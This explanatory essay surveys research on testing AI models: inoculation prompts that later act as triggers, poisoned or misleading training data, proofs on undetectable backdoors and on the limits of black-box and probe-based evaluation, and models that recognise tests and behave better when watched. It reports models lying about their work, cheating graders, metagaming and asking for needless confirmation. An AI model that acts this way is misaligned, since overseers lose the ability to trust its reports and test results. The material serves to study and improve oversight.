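Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a dataset with 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, among 3,000 harmless examples. When asked their name in that format, models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31 per cent of the time. The researchers then inoculated ten models by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. When tested without the instruction, seven of the ten gave the name Hitler at most 1 per cent of the time. When the researchers put the instruction back,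 the rate was nearly 100 per cent.

An instruction with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at substantial rates. Results varied widely between models that differed only in the random seed used in training. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never called themselves Hitler and others did so 90 per cent of the time. That prompt also raised the rate in models without inoculation, to 69 per cent, so inoculation can't fully explain its effect. When the researchers inoculated with a different sentence, only that sentence and its close paraphrases triggered the persona.

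Other groups have found similar triggers. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, brought back the unwanted behaviour with prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure or shared its keywords. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tested newer open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. In the main tests that could show a difference, 12 to 32 per cent of answers were misaligned when the training prompt was put back in.

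Africa and Holmes replace the English instruction with an invented token that they delete before release, so users can't type it. This cut the rate to 8 per cent or less. They conclude that the method leaves the behaviour in the model but makes ordinary inputs rarely trigger it. That might be enough for an overseer who cares only about outcomes. But the method failed for sycophancy and harassment. On two of the three models, an automated search using the weights also found prompts that restored at least part of the behaviour.

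The evidence is mixed. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment in models with 6.9 billion parameters from about 7 per cent to 0.3 per cent or less, and that some of the protection remained even with the inoculation prompt present.

### Searching with and without the training data

Suppose a model has a fault like the one from the fish recipes. One test prompt in 5,000 mentions the sea, and 5 per cent of the answers to those prompts are bad. On average, one random prompt in 100,000 then produces a bad answer, so by the 3/p rule a tester needs about 300,000 random prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. A tester who has read the training data and noticed the poisoned fish recipes can write prompts about the sea, and needs about 60 of them for the same chance.

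The random tester would also have only one strange answer, and would still have to work out that the sea caused it. If the fault were as weak as the one left after later harmless training (0.41 per cent), the informed tester would need about 730 prompts and the random tester about 3.7 million.

A tester who has the training records can use fewer prompts without knowing the exact cue. If the records point to 40 suspicious topics, testing each with 60 prompts takes 2,400 prompts. Without the records, a tester could try 5,000 equally common topics one at a time, but at 60 prompts each, that again takes 300,000. Searching by topic therefore saves prompts only when the tester can shorten the list of topics.

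For this kind of fault, a list of the training datasets might help an auditor more than the model's weights would. An auditor with the weights can examine what happens inside the model on any input, but still has to find the inputs that trigger the fault. Dubiński and colleagues think that someone who doesn't know about the bad data is unlikely to guess the cue, and that trying every possible cue may be impractical.

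A guided search can partly make up for missing records. Murray and colleagues built a program called SURF that needs only black-box access and a written description of the failure to look for. It combines up to five features, such as a language or a demand for a yes-or-no answer, and has a language model write prompts that contain them. A second language model scores the target's responses from 0 to 100. SURF then repeats the process, choosing features from the highest-scoring cases more often. With its typical settings, a full search takes up to about 108,000 prompts for each type of failure.

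The program found misplaced behaviour in every commercial model the researchers tested, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. In most of the searches they rechecked, the failures recurred tens of per cent of the time when they reworded the prompts. Like RareTrap, SURF works best when it has near misses to follow, so a fault that appears in only one in 20 sea-themed answers would be harder to find. Murray and colleagues also took the list of features from Tülu 3's published training data, so even this black-box search relied on knowledge of how developers train models.

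### Faults that the training data do not show

Reading the training data helps less when every example looks acceptable. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four small open models on advice that was appropriate in its own setting. Training on advice about choosing animals by sex in farming and breeding raised the rate of misaligned answers to questions about fairness between men and women from 0.6–3.4 per cent to 29.2–51.1 per cent. Training on advice to share research data and open-source code raised the rate on questions about users' private data from at most 2.4 per cent to 11.9–31.2 per cent.

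General tests missed nearly all of this. On the eight questions commonly used to detect emergent misalignment, none of the retrained models gave more than 2 per cent misaligned answers. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 training examples did not reliably reduce the privacy fault, but adding as few as 50 good examples about user privacy returned it to roughly its original level.

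Bakman and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to predict a model's alignment from its training data alone. The data could still help a tester choose questions, since someone who saw a thousand examples about selecting animals by sex might think to ask about selecting employees by sex. But the tester would have to imagine the related subjects where the same advice does harm, and there could be many. The researchers also wrote their test questions to resemble the training questions. Rewording the privacy questions made the effect less frequent but did not eliminate it, so a tester who guessed the subject but not the style would probably see it less often.

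Training data can pass on misalignment without containing anything a reader would recognise as a warning sign. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes training a model on number sequences written by a misaligned model. The new model could become misaligned too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A record of which model wrote the sequences would help an auditor much more than reading them, so auditors need to know where training data came from as well as what they contain.

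### How far the results carry over to production training

In most of these experiments, researchers fine-tuned a finished model on deliberately bad data, often in large proportions. Commercial developers train on far more varied data and try to filter out harmful examples. Dubiński and colleagues call their own set-up a toy setting. The measured rates therefore show that a clean average can hide a conditional fault, but they are weak evidence of how common such faults are in released products.

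Production training also differs in ways that seem to help. Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on its own answers, whereas most of the fine-tuning experiments used answers written by another model. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When they restored the inoculation prompt, 21.6 per cent of its answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them. In a similar experiment on DeepSeek-V3.1, including reasoning traces in the training data cut the rate from 6.3 to 3.1 per cent. But training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not help substantially.

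Evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed on whether inoculation prompting helps. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on coding problems that it could pass by cheating. The model became broadly misaligned, and inoculation prompting prevented this. They also cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues (2026) that found no measurable benefit from inoculation. Whether or not inoculation works, an outcome-only overseer can catch misbehaviour that spreads broadly more easily than misbehaviour that appears only under particular conditions.

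The closest evidence from production training is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), which reported that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has since used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. The tests behind the reported reduction left out the inoculation prompt, so they do not show whether the prompt can still trigger misalignment.

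MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried ordinary safety training, using chat-like prompts, on models that had learned to cheat. Misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. The cue was an ordinary one. A company could miss the fault if it tested the model only in conversation before using it as an agent, but could find it without any training records by testing the model on the job.

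## What has been proved about testing a model from outside

Since 2022, several researchers have proved theorems that bear on whether more or better tests can rule out problems in a model that has already passed many tests. Some limit what a tester can learn from a model's outputs, and others limit what an inspector can learn from its weights. The assumptions matter as much as the conclusions, and one result comes close to assuming what it concludes.

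### How much harm a clean test can miss

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) examines how accurately a tester can estimate the harm a model will do in use. The theorem concerns a safe model and an unsafe one that behave identically unless the input contains a trigger. The trigger has probability ε in the tests and a larger probability δ in real use. Each answer has a loss between 0 and 1, and L is the difference between the average loss with the trigger and the average loss without it. A passive tester draws m random inputs from the test distribution, sees the outputs, and knows nothing about the inputs the model will receive after release.

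Srivastava proves that, whatever method the tester uses, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The factor (1 − ε)ᵐ is the chance that none of the m tests contains the trigger. In that case, both models give the same answers, so the tester must give both the same estimate. But their true levels of harm differ by δL, so the estimate must be wrong by at least δL/2 for one of them. The proof's bound is looser than necessary by another factor of two, so the tester does somewhat worse than the formula suggests.

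Suppose the refund agent mishandles every claim in Portuguese and no others, so L is 1. One test claim in a million is in Portuguese, but after the shop expands abroad, one customer in ten writes in it. After 100,000 tests, the chance that none was in Portuguese is about 0.905, and the bound is about 0.023. The agent's failure rate is either zero or 10 per cent, and in the worse case the tester's estimate is off by at least 2.3 percentage points on average. Someone who ran no tests and guessed 5 per cent would be off by 5 points in either case. With 3 million tests, the bound falls to about 0.001, in line with the 3/n rule.

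The bound depends on the tester not knowing how the model will be used. If the shop knew that a tenth of its customers would write in Portuguese, it could test Portuguese claims and find the fault without access to the model's weights.

For an adaptive tester, who chooses each question in light of earlier answers, Srivastava proves a lower bound of (εL/4)(1 − mε). The proof scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs, so each new question has the same chance of hitting it, whatever the tester chooses. With the numbers above, the bound is only about two in ten million, because it depends on ε and not on δ. As Srivastava points out, real users also hit a randomly scattered trigger only one time in a million on average, which leaves little harm to underestimate. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that a clever tester would find a trigger that is common in use. Triggers such as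 languages and topics are not scattered at random, and search programs like SURF exploit that.

Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a trigger that an adaptive tester can't find but that real inputs always contain. The proof uses a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret. Whoever supplies the inputs in real use holds the secret and puts the trigger in every input. A tester without the secret, and with a realistic amount of computing time, can do only negligibly better than guessing whether the model is safe. The result does not hold if the tester can compute the function that the model uses to recognise the trigger. It also requires someone to prepare the inputs. A saboteur who controls both the model and its traffic could do that, but ordinary customers would not do it by accident.

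### What the white-box result assumes

Srivastava also proves a result for testers with white-box access, and concludes that looking inside the model avoids these limits. The tester has a probe, a program that reads the model's activations and reports whether the trigger is active. If the probe correctly classifies a share α₀ of ordinary inputs and a share α₁ of triggered ones, its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 0 for a probe that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The number of samples needed to estimate the harm to within an error e grows in proportion to 1/(γ²e²), however rare the trigger was in the original tests.

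But Srivastava assumes that the tester already knows how good the probe is. To measure how often it catches a trigger, the tester needs examples of the trigger, which are what the tester was trying to find.

The white-box tester also receives samples from real use, which the passive tester did not have. A tester who has those samples and can grade the answers doesn't need a probe. Outcome-only monitoring can estimate the average loss to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence by grading about 18,400 randomly chosen answers from real use, by the same standard inequality that Srivastava uses. Much of the white-box tester's advantage therefore comes from the data, although a probe could still help when answers are private or hard to grade.

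The derivation also contains a mistake, because Srivastava's formula for correcting the measured losses for the probe's errors doesn't work in general. Suppose a trigger appears in 10 per cent of inputs and always causes harm, other inputs never do, and the probe is right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds. The formula then gives a loss of 0.56 on triggered inputs, when the true loss is 1. The exact sample sizes in the theorem are therefore unreliable.

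### Identical now, different after one update

Developers retrain their models, and customers fine-tune models they have downloaded. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (ICML, 2026), Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues ask what a test before such an update can show about the model's behaviour afterwards.

They start with a list of forbidden pairs, each a question and an answer the model must not give. A model is aligned if it never produces a forbidden pair. It is robust for a particular set of training data if it stays aligned after a single training step of any size on those data. They prove, under mild technical conditions, that for any list and any training data, a model's being aligned does not guarantee that it is robust. They also prove that no black-box test can certify robustness, even with unlimited questions.

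The proof relies on different weights being able to produce the same behaviour. For example, a network with two weights might multiply its input by one and then by the other. Weights of 2 and 3 multiply the input by 6, and so do weights of 1 and 6, so no input can distinguish the two networks. But the same training step can make them behave differently, because it changes each weight according to that weight's effect on the output, which depends on the other weight. If a step adds a tenth of each weight to the other, 2 and 3 become 2.3 and 3.2, and the first network now multiplies by 7.36. In the second network, 1 and 6 become 1.6 and 6.1, which multiply the input by 9.76.

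Large networks have far more weights than they need for any one behaviour. Bakman and colleagues prove that this lets someone choose weights that leave today's behaviour unchanged but make a particular forbidden answer appear after one step. In a two-page summary, they say that a network with h units in its hidden layer can conceal up to h − 1 forbidden pairs this way.

They also trained two small language models to behave well until they were updated with a single training step on harmless data. The table gives results for the fragile version of Llama-3.2-3B.

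| Data used for the update | Safe answers to harmful requests | Correct answers to trivia questions | Recovery of "forgotten" private facts (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 95.4% | 54.9% | 0 |
| The 32 general examples used in building the model | 8.5% | 6.2% | 1 |
| Other examples from the same dataset | 9.4% | 8.1% | 1 |
| A different general dataset | 22.3% | 52.6% | 1 |
| Mathematics problems | 92.3% | 54.9% | 0 |

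The original Llama model hardly changed after any of these updates. The fragile one changed drastically, but mostly when the update resembled the one its makers had planned for, and updates on mathematics problems had little effect. When the researchers built fragile models for a step ten times smaller, those models either failed the tests before the update or didn't get much worse after it.

Unlike the networks in the proof, the fragile models did not behave exactly like safe ones, so a thorough enough test might have exposed them. Bakman and colleagues reply that an attacker could train the model to pass any known benchmark by adding its questions to the training data.

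The theorem applies only to models that are updated, and a company that repeats its tests after every update would see the change. The theorem matters most when one party tests the model and another updates it, as when an auditor approves a model that thousands of customers then fine-tune. An auditor could make the planned update on a copy and test the result if it had the weights or if the developer offered fine-tuning as a service.

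### Models that can tell a test from real use

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers models that pick up clues about whether they are being tested. The theorem assumes that the tester sees a finite set of interactions, that a model's behaviour may depend on clues related to the test, and that two possible models behave identically in those interactions but differently elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro concludes that no test of this kind can tell the two models apart.

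The proof is that models that behave identically in the test produce the same data with the same probabilities, so no rule for interpreting the data can tell them apart better than chance. The third assumption nearly contains this conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro describes the theorem as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility. In practice, repeating the same kind of test doesn't help, because the models would behave identically in the repeats too.

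Santos-Grueiro demonstrated this in a simulation where an agent crosses a grid containing lava and a bridge. The bridge has visible guardrails in every test, but only half the time in use. He compared a careful agent with one that takes short cuts when it sees few guardrails, running each 100,000 times in each setting. In the tests, the careful agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the other 0.008 per cent. In use, the careful agent failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the other 48.4 per cent. Removing some of the guardrails during testing would have revealed the difference.

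Santos-Grueiro also derives a more useful result, a limit on how differently a model can behave in tests and in use. If V is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of actions, and I is the information that the clues carry about which setting the model is in, then V ≤ √(2I). For example, if the two settings are equally likely and the clues let a model guess correctly 60 per cent of the time in each, I is about 0.02 and V can be at most about 0.2. If the clues carry no information, V is zero. A tester can therefore reduce the possible difference by making tests harder to recognise, without looking inside the model. But the limit applies to how often behaviour differs, not to how much harm results, so a difference of one action in a thousand would still matter if that action emptied the shop's bank account.

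To show that a language model can behave this way, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to print one label when its system prompt announced an evaluation and another when it announced deployment. The model printed the right label every time when given the exact prompts from training, but in only 459 of 2,880 cases when the prompts were reworded. In two thirds of the reworded cases, it printed no valid label. This model had learned to react to particular phrases, so a tester who varied the wording would quickly have noticed something odd.

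### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Researchers have also proved limits on white-box inspection. Most of these results concern backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model and can switch on with a trigger.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly. They prove that, if standard cryptography is secure, a dishonest trainer can add such a backdoor to any model. A tester who can run inputs through both the original and the backdoored model cannot feasibly find even one input on which they differ. Only someone with the key can trigger the backdoor, much as only the holder of a private key can sign a digital document.

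In this construction, an inspector with the weights might see that the model contains something extra, but could not feasibly produce an input that activates it. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some simple networks with one hidden layer of randomly chosen features, no efficient inspector can tell a backdoored network from a clean one, even with the weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. They have not proved this white-box result for networks in which every layer is trained, such as language models, although their black-box result covers every model.

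They also prove that anyone can rewrite a network as a somewhat larger one that behaves identically and that further training by gradient descent, the usual method, cannot change at all. A buyer therefore can't count on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. They suggest a defence that works without finding the backdoor, in which the buyer adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's answers. This can drown out a trigger that makes only a small change to the input, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger.

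Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. The defender doesn't have to search for a trigger, and only has to judge whether the input in front of it is one. They describe this as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a function that answers yes or no, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs as the trigger.
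3. The attacker makes an altered function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. It may examine the function's complete code.

With unlimited computing time, the defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d measures how flexible the attacker's class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. The defender learns a new function from a small sample of the original function's answers, repeats this many times, and takes a majority vote among the learned functions. Because altered answers are rare, most samples contain none, so the vote usually matches the original function before it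 was altered. If the vote disagrees with the function on the current input, the defender rejects the input. This method uses only outputs, so an overseer without the weights could in principle use it. But the version in the proof takes exponential time, which makes it impractical for large models.

Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence works for all programs of moderate size, assuming that one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation exist. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can work out how. With the strong form, an efficient defender can read every line of the altered program and still do almost no better than chance.

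Looking inside works for some simpler models. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and it needs many of them to single out one rare input. If inputs are uniformly random, a defender can count the questions used for the current input and reject the input if the count is unusually high. This takes no longer than running the tree once, which is far faster than learning a new function from the tree's answers.

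Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, ask whether one detector could catch every backdoor that comes from poisoned training data. They give the detector the entire training set and an exact description of what clean data look like. They prove that if the number of possible training examples is unlimited, every detector does no better than guessing against at least one attack.

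When the number of possible examples is finite, poisoned training data can be detected, but only if the training set is large enough. An attacker can draw the poisoned examples from a small, secret part of the possible ones, where each looks ordinary, so a detector that knows nothing about the attack could detect it only when examples began to repeat. As in the birthday problem, the required size grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible examples. A detector with a 10 per cent error rate would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training examples for CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, and at least about 100,000 for a small table of heart-disease records.

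This doesn't contradict the finding that training records help an auditor. An auditor can bring outside knowledge to the records, as someone who reads a recipe for cod with oleander leaves knows that oleander is poisonous, but a universal detector has no such knowledge. Pichler and colleagues conclude that detectors have to assume something about the attack or the data, and accept that some succeed in particular settings. They also criticise how researchers test detectors, because almost all the published defences they examined were tried only on backdoored models, with no figures for false alarms on clean ones.

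### Whether the worst case is likely

These proofs show that a bad model can exist, but not how likely a developer is to end up with one. Srivastava says the bounds do not imply that typical trained models hide behaviour this way. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training commonly produces their fragile models, and one of the researchers calls it unlikely in a blog post about the work, *LLM Misalignment Can be One Gradient Step Away*. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, sums up the objection as "SGD is not a cryptographer". SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard method for training neural networks.

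Haralambiev tries to answer the objection by arguing that if training rewards a model for justifying harmful behaviour, the model's reasons may become so complex that no efficient probe can predict when it will misbehave. Haralambiev labels this step a hypothesis, and the accompanying experiment doesn't test it well. The experiment used a model trained to respond with hostility to questions about losing weight, which it did 95 per cent of the time. Probes mostly missed the problem, but anyone who asked the model about dieting would have found it. The theorem behind the argument also looks too strong, because it treats the model's activations as no more informative than the input. A model that reacts to a trigger has to compute whether the trigger is present, and a probe might be able to read the result.

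A more convincing reply depends on where the model came from. A supplier with a reason to cheat can choose the worst case, so what is possible matters more than what is typical. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a model trained by an untrusted party has to accept the risk of a backdoor. A bank using such a model gains little from asking how often backdoors arise by accident.

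If the developer is honest, the cryptographic results matter much less, but the passive bound still applies. It requires only a condition that is rare in tests and common in use, not an attacker. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car that its makers tested mostly in dry weather and then sold to someone who lives where it snows. Tülu 3's false corrections also arose without anyone planting them. A model that fails after one harmless training step may never occur naturally, but Bakman and colleagues cite earlier work in which overfitting a model to ten harmless examples broke its safety training.

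Christiano and colleagues similarly think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like the obfuscated programs in their proof. They find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers still struggle to work out how such networks operate. They add that a developer has access to the whole training process, an advantage the defender in their theorem lacks. Even in their construction, a defender who had the secret key used to build the altered program could easily find the trigger.

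## Models that recognise a test, and tests built from real use

If the shop has never tested its refund agent in Portuguese, it can fix the test by adding Portuguese claims. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to deal with. Suppose the shop's test claims cover every language and every kind of complaint, but the customers all have names like "Test User 14". An agent that is strict about the refund policy only when a claim looks invented will pass, however many more such claims the shop adds. The claims are representative in language and subject, but the agent treats them differently from real ones, so the results don't show how it behaves in real use.

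*A Framework for Eval Awareness* sorts tests by whether the model believes it is being tested and whether it behaves as it would after release. A model may mistake a test for real work, such as designing a company's security systems, and still behave differently after release because the test was unrepresentative of the job it eventually gets. A model may also recognise a test and behave exactly as it would have anyway, in which case the recognition does no harm. So how often a model recognises tests doesn't show how misleading the tests are.

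### Noticing a test and guessing its purpose

Current models can identify most conventional tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and decide whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled as tests 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records in each group of conventional tests, and 5.4 per cent of real ChatGPT conversations. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

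Those figures measure how well GPT-5.2 recognises a test when asked. It raised the subject unprompted much less often. In its reasoning traces, it wrote that it was in an alignment test in 26.8 per cent of runs on a set of tests for scheming, 1.2 per cent of runs on tests for cheating, and 0.018 per cent of real conversations.

A model that notices a test may still misjudge what the test is for. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. They point out that a model can correctly infer that researchers are testing its alignment, but wrongly conclude that the researchers will reward it for following every instruction, including dangerous ones. A correct guess can also lead a model to behave well for a poor reason. In one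 of their examples, a model told not to use code considered using it secretly, but decided to obey after reasoning that someone might see.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* measured how much an open model's guess about the purpose of a test affects its compliance. The model, Qwen3-32B, complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. A tester who counted both as "evaluation awareness" would have missed this difference.

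Ordinary training can strengthen these habits. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied part of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote about being in one rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming in general also became more common on difficult engineering tests. Working out what a grader checks helps a model score highly, so the researchers think heavy reinforcement learning may favour it in any sufficiently capable model.

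Later training can make metagaming harder to see. In a test of whether o3 would falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 per cent of runs at a late stage of that training to 2.7 per cent at release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing the old reasons down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to tell which. Even the written reasoning took a lot of manual reading, because the model had begun to refer to its overseers with words like "watchers" and "scoreboard". *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open models it surveyed almost never wrote that they were being tested, and warns that anyone who monitors only outputs will systematically miss cases where a model acts on that awareness without mentioning it.

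### How recognition changes behaviour

An overseer with black-box access can still measure the effect of a cue by running a test with and without it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) did this in an environment that tempts models to cheat, adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent, but reduced that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent.

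The experiment covered one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The experiment measured only the effect of the extra line. If Fable 5.2 treated the task as a possible test even when the line was absent, its cheating rate in real work could be higher than 34 per cent.

On the rest of peralice's benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs on average, compared with about 30 per cent for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. When an automatic grader flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions, peralice at first thought the grader was wrong, because the model's account of them looked honest. But the numbers in that account differed from those in the code. The model also cheated on a task from a public benchmark with a flawed scoring system. peralice's impression was that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much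 as Opus 5.5.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model's internals to measure test awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading those internals reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

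cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that, a reader can't correct the audit results for it. The 43 per cent could include many cases in which the model would have made an equally good choice for another reason.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compares six models' success rates in safety tests with their success rates on comparable decisions in real use. The decisions came up in long tasks, when the agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to choose what to do. All six models did worse in the tests. The gaps were largest in the models that most often wrote down a wrong idea of what the test was for.

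Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was wrong. This is better evidence than the comparison between six models, although telling a model what a test measures also gives away part of the answer. The experiment shows that a model's guess about a test's purpose can change its behaviour, but not how much of the gap comes from wrong guesses.

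The result may also explain what peralice found. peralice added a line stating that the benchmark "measures agent behaviour", which revealed the test to Fable 5.2 and strongly hinted at its purpose. A line that mentioned only a test might have had less effect.

Other studies suggest that test awareness can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of a test and less when researchers added it. Ivanov, in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, quotes a similar finding from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Suppressing one internal signal of test awareness moderately increased the model's misaligned behaviour, to a rate above Opus 4.5's normal rate but below Sonnet 4.5's. In both cases, the unaltered tests made the model look safer than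 it was. But Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, note that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks there will be no real consequences, which would make it look more dangerous.

A tester therefore can't estimate a model's behaviour in real use by lowering its test results by a standard amount. Comparisons between versions can also be misleading, because a new model that is better than the old one at guessing what safety tests measure can get better scores while behaving the same in real use.

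### Replaying real conversations

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists several remedies, including keeping information about tests out of training, suppressing awareness, and making tests more like real use. OpenAI's deployment simulation, published in June 2026, is an attempt at the last of these. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The part that remains is called the prefix.
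2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Grade the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share that fail is the forecast of how common it will be after release.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and check the forecast.

The shop could do the same by giving last month's refund claims to a new version of its agent and recording the decisions without paying anyone. The shop wouldn't see how customers react, because the simulation stops after one reply. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

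OpenAI's researchers applied the method to four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and the researchers first removed identifying information. They excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims about using a tool. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies, and for the kinds that involve deception it also read the model's reasoning trace. OpenAI's version is therefore not purely outcome-only monitoring, although the same steps would work with graders that saw only the replies.

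GPT-5.2 labelled the replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1 per cent compared with 5.4 per cent). Under the bound that Santos-Grueiro proved, removing clues in this way limits how differently a model can behave in tests and in use. But in this check, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. When a developer tests a new model, the earlier replies come from an older model, and the check doesn't show whether the new model would notice.

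### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI already had a set of difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with the simulation on nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases. In 13 cases, the rate of disallowed content in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92 per cent), and the older prompts did so in 7 (54 per cent).

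Three of the older prompts' six misses were on extremist content, where the prompts gave a rate of zero for every model and so couldn't predict any change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the older prompts 9 times. The simulation was better at detecting large changes, which matter most to someone deciding whether to release a model.

The forecast rates were also generally close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a 0.91 correlation on a logarithmic scale.

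The correlation between forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour is less impressive than it sounds. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so even a crude forecast will put them in roughly the right order. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the actual rates. The rates for the previous model, GPT-5.2, predict them almost as well, with a correlation of about 0.87.

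Before looking at how GPT-5.4 behaved in use, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that the simulation would forecast its rates of misbehaviour better than assuming that nothing would change. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. A developer can't use this difference to decide when to trust the forecast, because nobody knows before release which rates will change that much.

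The table shows three forecasts that improved on the old rate and three that were worse.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
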